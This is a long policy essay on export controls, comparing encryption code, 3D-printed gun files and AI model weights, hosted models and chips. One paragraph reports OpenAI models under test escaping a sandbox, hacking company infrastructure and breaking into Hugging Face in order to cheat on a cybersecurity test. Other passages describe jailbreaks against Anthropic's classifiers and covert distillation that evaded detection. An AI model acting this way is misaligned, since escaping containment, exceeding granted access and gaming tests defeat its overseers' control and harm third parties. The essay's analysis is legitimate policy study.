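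Late in 1996 President Clinton moved the licensing of nonmilitary encryption to the Commerce Department, which controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. Encryption still got harsher treatment than other software. Commerce normally made exceptions for software that was publicly available, came out of basic research or was already available from foreign sources, but it allowed none of these for encryption. Its definition of "export" included putting code on a website that people abroad could reach, unless the publisher took adequate precautions to keep them out. It also included deemed exports, which are releases of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States that the law treats as exports to that person's country. Commerce exempted source code printed on paper but controlled the same text on a floppy disk, and it reserved the right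 to restrict printed code that was easy to scan.

In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. Judge Fletcher wrote for the majority that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations, so the First Amendment protected it as speech. She objected above all to the licensing procedure. Officials had 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the president, who had no deadline, and rejected applicants could not go to court. She added that much software is surely not expressive. Judge Nelson, dissenting, argued that most people who obtain encryption code want to use it rather than read it, so exporting it is closer to shipping a device than to publishing an article.

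The ruling never became binding law. The Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, but never reheard it. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, says the government settled first, while Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, says the rehearing had become moot.

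In January 2000 the Commerce Department relaxed its rules to let companies sell retail encryption products of any strength to most countries after a single technical review, and to let programmers post open source code if they notified the government. Encryption made for military use stayed on the Munitions List, embargoed countries remained off limits, and the government still reviewed some products before export. These remaining controls mostly applied to companies and governments that officials could identify, and did not depend on keeping published code inside the country.

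Foreign availability and commercial need probably did more than the courts to end the remaining encryption controls. Programmers outside the United States could write strong encryption themselves, so the rules cost American companies sales without keeping the product from foreign buyers. Online shopping and banking also could not grow safely without strong encryption. The 2000 rules freed finished retail products as well, while the panel in Bernstein's case had protected only source code that cryptographers exchange to communicate ideas. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that represented Bernstein, still credits his case with changing the rules.

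### The pistol that stayed online

Defense Distributed, a Texas organisation that promotes access to guns, began posting free gun files in 2012. The best known were for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol that almost anyone with a 3D printer could make. On 8 May 2013 the State Department asked the organisation to remove the files, on the grounds that posting them where foreigners could download them was an export of technical data.

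Defense Distributed complied, but many people already had copies. According to Small Arms Defense Journal, the organisation said users had downloaded the files "hundreds of thousands of times" within days. A lower figure of just over 100,000 in two days also circulates. Davis noted in September 2016 that the files were still available on sites such as The Pirate Bay.

A recall that works for shells would have achieved little here. If the Army recalls 100,000 faulty shells and gets back 99.9 percent of them, the remaining 100 are a much smaller danger. But even if a publisher persuaded 99.9 percent of 100,000 downloaders to delete a file, any one of the 100 remaining copies could be copied to replace all the others.

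The controls did restrain the organisation that obeyed them. Defense Distributed stopped posting new files and asked the State Department which ones needed a licence. The regulations provided for a preliminary answer within 10 working days, but EFF says the Department took nearly two years and acted only after Defense Distributed sued. When the organisation asked the courts to suspend the approval requirement, the Fifth Circuit refused, holding that the trial judge could reasonably put national security first. The majority declined to decide whether the files were speech.

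Davis also pointed out that American citizens could legally make these guns whatever the court decided. The State Department wanted to keep the files from foreigners, but a free public download reaches Americans and foreigners alike. Defense Distributed sold a small computer-controlled milling machine called the Ghost Gunner. The Department did not restrict exports of the machine or its manual, but it did restrict the files used to make a rifle part with it, although these were much easier to send abroad.

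In a 2018 settlement, the State Department agreed to let the files go online, but a group of states sued and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the release. In January 2020 the government moved most nonmilitary firearms from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's control. Commerce generally does not control published information, but it made an exception for files that someone can feed straight into a printer or milling machine to make a gun or its frame. The exception took effect in 2021 after more litigation, so federal law still controls some gun files even when their publisher gives them away.

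### From the file to the part

Domestic gun law gave regulators a physical object to control. Federal law treats only the lower receiver of an AR-15 rifle, the part to which the others attach, as the firearm. The receiver normally carries the serial number, and buying one may require a background check, but people can usually buy barrels and magazines anonymously. Sellers used this definition to offer "80 percent" receivers, metal parts that were not quite finished and so did not legally count as firearms. A buyer who finished the drilling and milling could then build a rifle that nobody could trace.

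In 2022 the federal firearms agency, the ATF, extended its rules to parts kits and unfinished frames and receivers that a buyer can readily turn into a working gun. The rule required commercial sellers to hold a licence, mark the items with serial numbers and run background checks on buyers. The Supreme Court upheld it 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* in March 2025. Justice Gorsuch's opinion describes someone who made a gun in 21 minutes from a pistol kit they had never seen before. The challengers had argued that the rule was invalid in all its applications, so the Court did not decide whether it lawfully covers every kit or part.

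Controlling gun parts suits the munitions tradition better than banning downloads does, because inspectors can count a parts company's stock and the company can check its customers. But parts controls do not stop someone from printing a receiver at home, and Defense Distributed's files include one for a working plastic AR-15 receiver. Anyone with a copy of that file can get around the parts control too, so both barriers fail together in a common-cause failure.

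New Jersey also kept trying to control the files. In July 2018 its attorney general threatened Defense Distributed with legal action, and that November the legislature made it a crime to give printable gun code to anyone in the state who is not a registered or licensed manufacturer. By then Defense Distributed had taken the files off its website and was mailing them to customers on USB drives. It returned to the web in 2020 with a system that screens out people outside the United States and people in New Jersey who have no federal firearms licence. The law has therefore made the original publisher vet its users, but it cannot control who downloads anonymous copies from other sites.

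### Whether model weights are speech

A developer who wants to publish model weights against the government's wishes could make much the same argument as Bernstein. American courts would first ask whether the First Amendment covers the activity and, if it does, then ask whether it protects the activity against the particular law.

Defense Distributed challenged the New Jersey law, and in February 2026 the Third Circuit ruled against it. Writing for the court, Judge Krause held that the First Amendment can cover computer code, but not purely functional code with no expressive purpose or use. She rejected the argument that code is speech because it can convey information. As the law professor Orin Kerr had pointed out, robbing a bank also teaches people how to rob a bank, but that doesn't give anyone a right to do it. Under the ruling, a court deciding whether code is covered should consider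 its technical form, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what, if anything, it communicates.

Defense Distributed lost because its complaint did not explain what its files do or what they express, and the company had turned down an earlier chance to amend it. The court never decided whether a gun file is speech. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) says the ruling improves technology companies' chances because it confirmed that the First Amendment covers some code. Josh C, in *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*, reports that the Third Circuit refused a rehearing in April. In August, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court whether communicative code is covered "without more". Edwards (2026), in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey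 AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*, reports that the Court told New Jersey to respond.

Rozenshtein, a law professor, argues that model weights are not speech even if Bernstein's source code was. Programmers write source code partly for one another, while weights are lists of billions of numbers that even a skilled engineer cannot understand by reading. People use them mainly to make a computer run the model. He allows for exceptions, such as publishing weights to protest AI regulation, and he accepts that people may have a right to use models. But most people use hosted models and do not need the weights.

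Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, takes the opposite view. He regards weights as data, not instructions, because separate algorithms do the computing and the weights encode a body of human writing that the developer chose. The Supreme Court has protected editors who compile other people's speech, and he sees choosing training data as the same kind of judgment. For example, a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC transcripts. He does not think it matters that people cannot read weights, because they cannot read the raw data of a digital photograph either.

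Paradis has the stronger argument about readability. However, a photograph file decodes to the picture its author chose, whereas weights produce answers that the developer has never seen and may not want. Rozenshtein's point about use also seems stronger under Krause's test, since most people download weights to run them. A researcher who shares weights so that colleagues can study how a model works would have a better claim to coverage. The same file might therefore be covered for one person but not for another, which suits a court deciding a single case but gives a regulator little guidance on a public download.

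Even if the First Amendment covers model weights, a restriction on them could survive. In *Corley*, a 2001 case about a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, the Second Circuit treated code shared among programmers as speech, yet it upheld the ban because the ban targeted what the program did. Paradis wants courts to apply a tougher test to language models, under which a law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, but he concedes that national security laws have sometimes survived such a test. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* calls the free-speech objection to SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, "quite weak", though its authors disagree about the bill's merits. Others want to test the point in court. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, thezvi quotes the policy writer Dean Ball asking which facts would best show that creating, distributing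 and using frontier AI is protected expression.

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) finds it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections. The Bernstein case supports this advice, because the panel objected mainly to procedure. Fletcher measured the encryption rules against three requirements from an older Supreme Court case on film censorship: a short, fixed time limit, a prompt hearing before a judge, and a duty on the government to go to court and prove its case. A legislature could write all three into a licensing law for weights now, without waiting for the courts to decide whether weights are speech.

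### Whether controls work on things people can copy

An export control can be lawful and still fail. After the government restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models in June, *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (Sherman, 2026) argued that export controls on software, data and other intangible goods have historically fared far worse than controls on physical ones. *From PGP to Mythos*, published by *TechCrunch* that month, similarly describes the results of earlier attempts to contain encryption and spyware as very uneven.

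Tech Policy Press points out that policy debates after the encryption lawsuits established that the government can control intangible code. This is compatible with Sherman's argument, since the government may have the authority to do something it does badly. The two cases here mostly support him, though the controls did have effects. Software companies told the National Research Council in 1996 that they held back criticism of the rules because they were at the regulators' mercy, and Defense Distributed stopped publishing new files. The controls most restricted Americans who followed the law, and did much less to stop foreign buyers who could get the code elsewhere.

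Regulators should have fewer independent sources of weights to worry about than they had with Snuffle. One student could write four pages of encryption code, and so could many people abroad, but few organisations can pay for the computing power to train a frontier model. Running a large model also requires suitable hardware, as using a gun file requires a printer. *Export Controls and Intangible Goods*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, therefore stresses that hardware still matters when governments design controls on AI. Chips give regulators a physical part to count, as the receiver did in gun law, although running a finished model takes far fewer of them than training it did. These hardware requirements don't make published weights any harder to copy. Chinese companies also already publish strong models, so the foreign-availability argument from the 1990s applies to any American model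 that is no better than theirs.

The variety of uses makes regulation harder. New Jersey's law covers digital models that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or its parts. Defense Distributed called this wording too vague, but Krause replied that the law covers only a narrow class of files and that a court can decide whether a file meets the test, whatever else it may do. A similar law against any AI model that may be used to write malicious software would cover nearly every capable model.

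Encryption is the closer parallel to general-purpose AI because both banks and smugglers used it. But encryption mainly protects people, so the government could expect a large gain in security from letting it spread. With a general-purpose model, the balance between protection and harm varies by task. A model that helps hospitals summarise records may also help someone attack their computers, so the argument for relaxing export controls on encryption does not show that publishing the model's weights would make the public safer.

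Export law also treats published software differently from unpublished software. Harvard Law Review describes an exception for widely disseminated software as a plausible way for Anthropic to contest the June order. Commerce denied encryption software this kind of exception in the 1990s and later denied it to gun files ready for 3D printing. It was more lenient with AI. A January 2025 rule would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights, because officials judged that, at the time, the benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks. A developer could therefore have escaped the control by publishing its model's weights. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

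Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work on open-weight models if officials apply them at the right chokepoints. For the weights themselves, this means acting before release. The State Department's letter to Defense Distributed came after people had downloaded its gun files, and a similar letter to an AI developer would be just as late.

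A hosted model avoids this problem but creates another. Foreign users needed a copy of PGP or the Liberator, but, as Tech Policy Press notes, a hosted model can stay in one place while people all over the world use it. A ban on exporting weights would not affect their requests. Just Security gives the example of a user in a restricted country who tries to get an American model to write code for a missile guidance system. If the attempt succeeds, controlled technical data has left the United States in an answer that did not exist until the user asked, so no official could have listed it or reviewed it for a licence beforehand.

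## Physical custody: guarded and published model weights, and Moonshot's Kimi models

Officials cannot list in advance every dangerous answer a model might give, but the model is a file in a known place, and its developer can guard it. Armed forces also guard their weapons, and their records show how well custody works for solid objects with serial numbers.

### Losses from guarded armories

The Department of Defense manual *Physical Security of Sensitive Conventional Arms, Ammunition, and Explosives* (DoDM 5100.76, 2012) sets out the American rules. A new armory must resist a break-in with hand or battery-powered tools for at least 10 minutes. If a rack and its guns weigh less than 500 pounds, the unit must bolt the rack to the building or chain it to other racks so that together they weigh more than that. Anyone who takes out a weapon must sign a log with the time and reason, and staff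 must promptly investigate any weapon not returned on time. The unit must count every weapon by serial number once a month, and neither the armorer nor the person who did the previous month's count should do it. If the count is short, nobody may attribute the loss to a paperwork error until an investigation has ruled out theft.

The US military still loses weapons. In 2021 the Associated Press (AP) found that it had lost at least 1,900 firearms during the 2010s, some of them to thieves. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why are US military weapons going missing?*, which carried the investigation, calls the figure "certainly an undercount". The AP compiled it from criminal case files and small-arms registries because the Army and the Air Force could not readily say how many weapons they had lost. The War Horse, a news site that covers the military, recalled in 2024 that Pentagon spokesman John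 Kirby had told the AP the military could account for 99.999 percent of its firearms. The military has about 4.5 million small arms, so the remaining 0.001 percent would be 45 guns, whereas the AP's figure averages 190 a year. Even so, losing about one weapon in 24,000 each year is a good record for things that soldiers handle every day.

The records can also be wrong. In 2018 police in Albany, New York, linked a series of shootings to a Beretta pistol that belonged to the Army. According to the AP's account in the Daily Herald, inventory records still placed it 600 miles away, at Fort Bragg in North Carolina. In Afghanistan someone cut the padlock on an Army container and took 65 pistols of the same type. Nobody noticed the theft until the empty boxes turned up weeks later.

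Control was much weaker over weapons the United States had bought for someone else. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated in *Afghanistan Security* (2009) that US commands lacked complete records for about 87,000 of the 242,000 weapons they had shipped for Afghan forces, or 36 percent. The commands could not provide serial numbers for about 46,000 of these weapons, and they had no record of where the other 41,000 were. Missing records do not prove theft. But the Department of Defense already counted its own weapons by serial number, and it had never made clear whether the same rule covered weapons it was holding for the Afghans. After the audit, the command in Afghanistan ordered monthly counts of every weapon, with American mentors recounting 10 percent.

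### Guarding a file that a thief can copy

Counts like these would miss a stolen model, because a thief can copy the weights and leave the original in place. Unlike recovering a stolen pistol, recovering a stolen file may not end the theft, because the thief may have kept another copy. Guarding weights therefore means controlling which people and programs can read the file and monitoring the data that leaves the computers that store it.

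The best-known scale for the security of model weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research institute. The report describes 38 ways to steal a developer's weights and sets out five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should usually defeat.

| Level | Attackers it should usually defeat | Their rough resources |
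|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies on routine operations | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

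The lower levels mostly require precautions that any careful company takes. At the higher levels, a developer keeps its weights on a few isolated machines, lets very few people near them, and physically limits how much data can leave. Nevo and colleagues thought companies could not reach the fifth level without years of work and government help.

Limiting outgoing data works because weights are bulky. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). At one byte for each, the file would take up 2.8 terabytes. A thief who could send out 100 megabits per second would need

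2,800,000,000,000 × 8 ÷ 100,000,000 = 224,000 seconds

or about two and a half days. If the developer held unexplained outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, the same theft would take more than eight months, which gives its security staff a fair chance of noticing. The cap does nothing about an employee who walks out with a disk, so the developer still needs guards and searches like those at an arms depot.

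Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025, among more than 100 security controls it introduced with its Claude Opus 4 model. It designed the controls to stop criminals and other non-state attackers, but not state programs that specifically target the company. Its stated aim was therefore about RAND's third level at most. Google DeepMind used RAND's levels in its own safety framework the same year. Outsiders can say less about defences in 2026, because a company that described its own in detail would help attackers.

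One failure that did become public that year started inside a developer. Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) recounts how, in July, OpenAI models under test hacked the company's own infrastructure to get out of a sandbox, a closed test environment. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. They were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, not steal weights. RAND's third level covers insiders, but it was written mainly with employees in mind. A developer now also has to guard its weights against the models it runs on its own computers.

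Guarding a model's weights also protects only a short lead. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found in July that leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones. A stolen rifle will still fire in thirty years, but a stolen model is worth most in the months before someone publishes an equally good one. Strong security is still worth building because it protects each new model during those months. It cannot keep an ability out of circulation for long if other companies are about to publish models that have it.

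### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor may not need the weights, because it can distil the model by sending it many questions, keeping the best answers and training its own model on them. Companies often distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, defending this as a vital part of open innovation.

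On 22 July 2026 Kratsios wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, had covertly distilled its American competitor Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 six days earlier. According to the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*, he said Moonshot used an internal platform to distill American models on a large scale, and that the platform let it switch quickly between several ways of accessing them to avoid detection. In an April memo, Kratsios had already accused mostly China-based groups of using proxy accounts and jailbreaks to extract proprietary information, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

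Moonshot had not responded when Park wrote *White House Alleges Moonshot AI Conducted 'Covert Industrial Distillation' of Anthropic's Fable*. China's Ministry of Commerce responded in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a statement translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The ministry said the accusations lacked any actual evidence, pointed to the extremely short interval between the Chinese and American releases, and added that many American companies distil Chinese models. Even if many American companies do so, that would not show that Moonshot had not distilled Fable.

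The argument about timing is somewhat persuasive. Anthropic had released Fable only in June, as Nusca (2026) notes in Fortune, so Moonshot had less than seven weeks to use Fable's answers before releasing K3. That seems too short to build a model of K3's size around them, though it could have been enough for a last round of training. Uren also cites two Americans who doubted that distillation explained K3's quality: Dean Ball, who had become head of strategic futures at OpenAI, and Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who thinks distillation matters less as training methods change.

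K3's results on hacking tests are ambiguous evidence on the accusation that Moonshot trained it on Claude's answers. According to NIST, the US government's standards institute, K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in turning a software flaw into a working attack. That beat GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model on such tasks. But TechInformed reports that on 41 tasks involving a part of the Chrome browser, K3 never reached the final stage, running code of its choice, while the strongest comparison models did so on 20 tasks on average. The Decoder offers an explanation consistent with the accusation. Anthropic's safety classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so a company that trained on Claude's answers would have collected few examples of that skill.

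The scores would look much the same if Moonshot had done little training on hacking. By October, its next model had become far better at hacking after more training, and Moonshot traced the improvement to its own training data. Moonshot therefore does not seem to have needed Fable for this ability, whether or not Fable contributed to K3.

Guarding Fable's weights could not have prevented what Kratsios described. If a competitor collected a million answers of 8,000 characters each, it would have about eight gigabytes of text, 1/350 the size of a 2.8-terabyte weights file. Those answers would leave the provider's servers by the same route as every paying customer's answers, so a limit on outgoing data strict enough to block them would also block service to paying customers. The nearest parallel in munitions is reverse engineering, when a country captures a missile and copies it. An army can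 try not to lose its missiles, but an AI company sells answers to strangers, so it has to look for suspicious customers, such as groups of accounts that ask similar questions in bulk. The platform that Kratsios described would have been built to defeat that kind of search.

If classifiers keep a model from writing advanced attacks for anyone, a competitor can copy the model's general programming skill from its answers but will have trouble copying its most dangerous ability. The provider then has a kind of custody over that ability, as long as nobody finds a jailbreak.

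### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot later published K3's weights. In October it prepared to publish a stronger model, K3.1 Pro, and this time it tried to make the weights less dangerous first. This is the top step in the munitions standard's design order of precedence, eliminating the hazard.

It is also one of the few safety measures that can keep working after a model is published. Uren cites research from May showing that users can quickly remove a published model's safeguards. K3's safeguards were weak even before anyone tampered with them. According to TechInformed, they did not stop the model from attempting attacks when US government agencies tested it.

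*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot saw the model get steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training went on. The company traced the improvement partly to security material in the general data it used for mid-training, a stage between a model's broad first training and its final tuning. The other source was a set of security exercises in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed the security material from both stages for the version it meant to publish and kept the general programming tasks.

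Moonshot then measured the difference with an in-house test based on recently disclosed flaws in widely used software, including the Linux kernel, with the software's defences switched on. The model got the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. A version trained on all the data solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the version for release solved 81 percent. K3 had solved 33.3 percent, and V4.1-Flash, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, solved 85.7 percent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

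Without the removal, K3.1 Pro would have gained 57.2 points over K3. The removal took away 9.5 of them, or about a sixth. It also doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, which sounds more impressive. But attackers who fail with one flaw can try another. If the results were independent, someone with two such flaws to work on would fail at both only about 4 percent of the time:

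0.19 × 0.19 ≈ 0.036

By the munitions standard, Moonshot did not eliminate this hazard. The change would not lower it by even one probability level, because neighbouring levels on that scale differ by a factor of ten or more. An engineer would count Moonshot's work as a small design alteration, which is the second step. The Army engineers who replaced TNT with IMX-101 had an easier problem, because an explosive's power and its sensitivity to a knock are separate properties, and they could keep one while reducing the other. Moonshot, by contrast, wanted to keep a programming skill while removing one use of it.

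Moonshot aimed to avoid publishing weights that would push the frontier of hacking ability further, according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026). It did not promise to eliminate the hazard. By the company's own account, K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and also behind DeepSeek's open model, so the release probably gave attackers little they could not already get. The rule's weakness is that it sets no fixed limit. Each time a competitor releases something stronger, the level Moonshot considers acceptable rises, and if every company follows the same rule, none has a reason to stop at any particular level.

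Moonshot may also have been cautious because China had proposed new export controls the week before. These would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for finding software flaws.

Removing the skill completely would also have hurt defenders, who use it too. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July break-in with leading closed models, their safeguards interfered, because the work involved sending the models real attack code and the providers could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware, and the model worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that wide access favours defenders in general, because they outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their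 software before releasing it. His argument applies best to organisations that fix flaws quickly. A hospital running old software may be unable to fix a known flaw for months.

### When a hazard can be separated from general skill

Researchers had much better results with biology. In August 2025 Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues published *Deep Ignorance*, for which they trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch after filtering out documents containing knowledge relevant to biological threats. The resulting models knew little about the subject and did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tests. When the researchers tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text, the models resisted this far better than models with conventional safeguards. However, the filtered models could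 still use dangerous information supplied with the question, for instance through a search tool.

Part of the difference is that *Deep Ignorance* removed facts, while Moonshot was trying to remove a skill. Scientists learned how particular pathogens behave by experiment, and a model that has never read their results will struggle to work them out by reasoning. To exploit a software flaw, a model has to read code, guess where it goes wrong, test the guess and try again, which is also how programmers fix bugs. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes training the model on hundreds of kinds of task together and seeing gains in all of them. A model that becomes much better at programming in this way will probably become better at hacking even if its developer never shows it an attack.

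Two other differences complicate the comparison. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data before training began, whereas K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, and Moonshot appears to have left the earliest training unchanged. If K3 had already been trained on a great deal of material about hacking, removing such material from later training would have had a limited effect, so K3.1 Pro may understate what a developer could achieve by filtering from the start. K3.1 Pro also has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, which may make filtering less effective, because a larger model may be able to fill gaps in its knowledge from related facts that the filter let through.

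Before relying on removing dangerous material from training data, a developer would need to know whether the danger comes from facts in recognisable documents or from an ability that ordinary tasks also require. Hacking mostly depends on such an ability, and no filter can remove every ordinary programming task without ruining the product. Knowledge about pathogens is easier to find and remove, and *Deep Ignorance* suggests that restoring it takes real effort. That is more encouraging than the worked example by Feakins and colleagues, in which the developer had to assume that some of the relevant text would stay in the data.

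The developer would also need to know whether users can supply the information that filtering removed. Someone with a textbook or a search engine can give a filtered model the facts it lacks, much as anyone could complete Bernstein's encryption program with a public hash function. Filtering therefore protects best against people who would not know what to look for, and less against a trained biologist who already has the relevant papers and needs help with one step. A company that hosts its model could combine filtering with checks on what the model retrieves, but people who run a published model choose their own search tools.

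### Moving custody to the chips

If developers cannot secure all model weights or remove every danger from them, governments could guard the machines that run the models. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) proposes that states treat advanced AI chips somewhat like fissile material, by tracking them, licensing exports and keeping them from hostile groups. Features built into a chip could help by confirming its location or disabling it outside authorised places. Khawam thinks export controls can still work at chokepoints after a developer has published its weights, and chips are an obvious candidate for one.

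Chips carry serial numbers, few companies make the best ones, and a stolen chip is missing from its rack. A Department of Defense manual gives a weapon a higher security category if one person can carry it and if it works without other components. Weights are very portable, but they can't run without hardware, which is why chips matter. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, K3.1 Pro would take up 1.4 terabytes of memory and need five of Nvidia's GB300 chips just to hold it. A government that controlled such chips could limit who trains large models and how many copies anyone runs at once.

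But a government can't learn who is using chips just by counting them. According to Park, Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had got around the export controls by using GB300 servers in Thailand. If so, the chips could have been where the records placed them while someone in China used them over the internet. Inspectors would need to know who the server owner's customers are as well as which chips it holds. Officials can put pressure on an owner they know. In November, TechNode carried a report that Oracle had cancelled a $7 billion lease of AI chips to the Chinese company Tencent under US pressure. But the GAO's findings in Afghanistan suggest that records can quickly become unreliable after a transfer. The United States lost track of weapons it had itself bought and was giving to an ally, and most AI chips go to private companies that don't have to report a monthly count to it.

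A second difficulty is that other countries make chips. When the weights came out, Huawei announced support for running K3.1 Pro on two of its systems, the Atlas A3 and Ascend 950. TechNode carried a report that DeepSeek planned to train its next major model on Huawei chips. The United States can't count Huawei's chips or switch them off, though American controls may still matter if those chips are slower or scarcer.

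A limit on chips becomes less effective as training requires fewer of them, even where officials can enforce it. Moonshot says that K3's design delivers 2.5 times as much intelligence per unit of computing as before, according to The Decoder. Suppose this means that a company can reach the same ability with 40 percent of the chips, and that a model worth worrying about takes 10,000 chips to train today. After one such improvement it would take 4,000, after two 1,600 and after three 640. A government trying to keep such models out of reach would have to track ever smaller purchases, and would soon be inspecting universities and ordinary companies. Uranium is easier to police in this respect because better bomb designs reduce the amount a weapon needs much more slowly.

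Open releases remove the cost of training for everyone but the developer. A person who wants to misuse K3.1 Pro needs only enough hardware to run it, which they can rent by the hour from a company that has no reason to ask what it is for. The US administration has not chosen to cut off open releases, and it defended open-weight models even while it accused Moonshot. Chip controls therefore offer little protection against a single attacker who downloads the model and rents a server. They are most useful against a state or company that wants to train the next frontier model or run today's models at very large scale.

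## Vetted users: the June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The provider of a hosted model can turn away people it does not trust, but it first has to know who they are. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep two hosted models from foreigners. Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone.

### One model in two forms

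Anthropic first offered a model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. It was unusually good at finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic at first considered it too dangerous for the public, according to *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026). It gave access only through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend computer systems or run critical infrastructure. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* reports that the programme grew from a small group to several hundred organisations around the world.

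On 9 June Anthropic released a successor in two forms that share the same underlying model, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for its Glasswing partners. Fable 5 has safety classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation. When one triggers, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. Mythos 5 runs without the cybersecurity block.

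Anthropic tuned the classifiers to err on the side of blocking, and they triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. In its tests, which included no attempts to get around the classifiers, they stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks. Outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, and found none. However, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days.

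Anthropic conceded at launch that it probably could not prevent every universal jailbreak. It aimed to make them so slow and costly to develop that its staff would notice, and it required business customers to let it keep records of their use for 30 days. So for Fable 5, the company relied on engineered features, the third step in the munitions standard's order of precedence, and on monitoring use. For Mythos 5, it removed one of those features and relied on its choice of users.

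### Eighteen days in June

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. US citizens and lawful permanent residents could still use the models.

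The order took effect at once. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all customers. An ammunition depot could obey a similar order the same day because it already has a roster of the people who may draw from it. An AI provider has no such roster, and the few details it holds about most users do not reveal citizenship. Those details do little to distinguish a French engineer working in Ohio from her American neighbours, or an American on holiday in Paris from a local.

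Two weeks later the government let a limited group use Mythos 5 again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the group included more than 100 US institutions, among them large companies and government agencies. Foreign employees of these institutions and of Anthropic could also use the model. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the department had assessed the "diversion risks" and attached a list of approved entities to its letter. Lutnick could change that list at any time, as The State of AI's *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5* notes. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and the public got Fable 5 back the next day.

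So Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. This is hard to explain if the danger depended only on what the model would do when asked, but it fits the way armed forces handle weapons, giving the more dangerous ones only to people they have checked. Officials knew at least which institutions would be using Mythos 5 and left each one to answer for its own staff, whereas nobody could have produced such a list for Fable 5.

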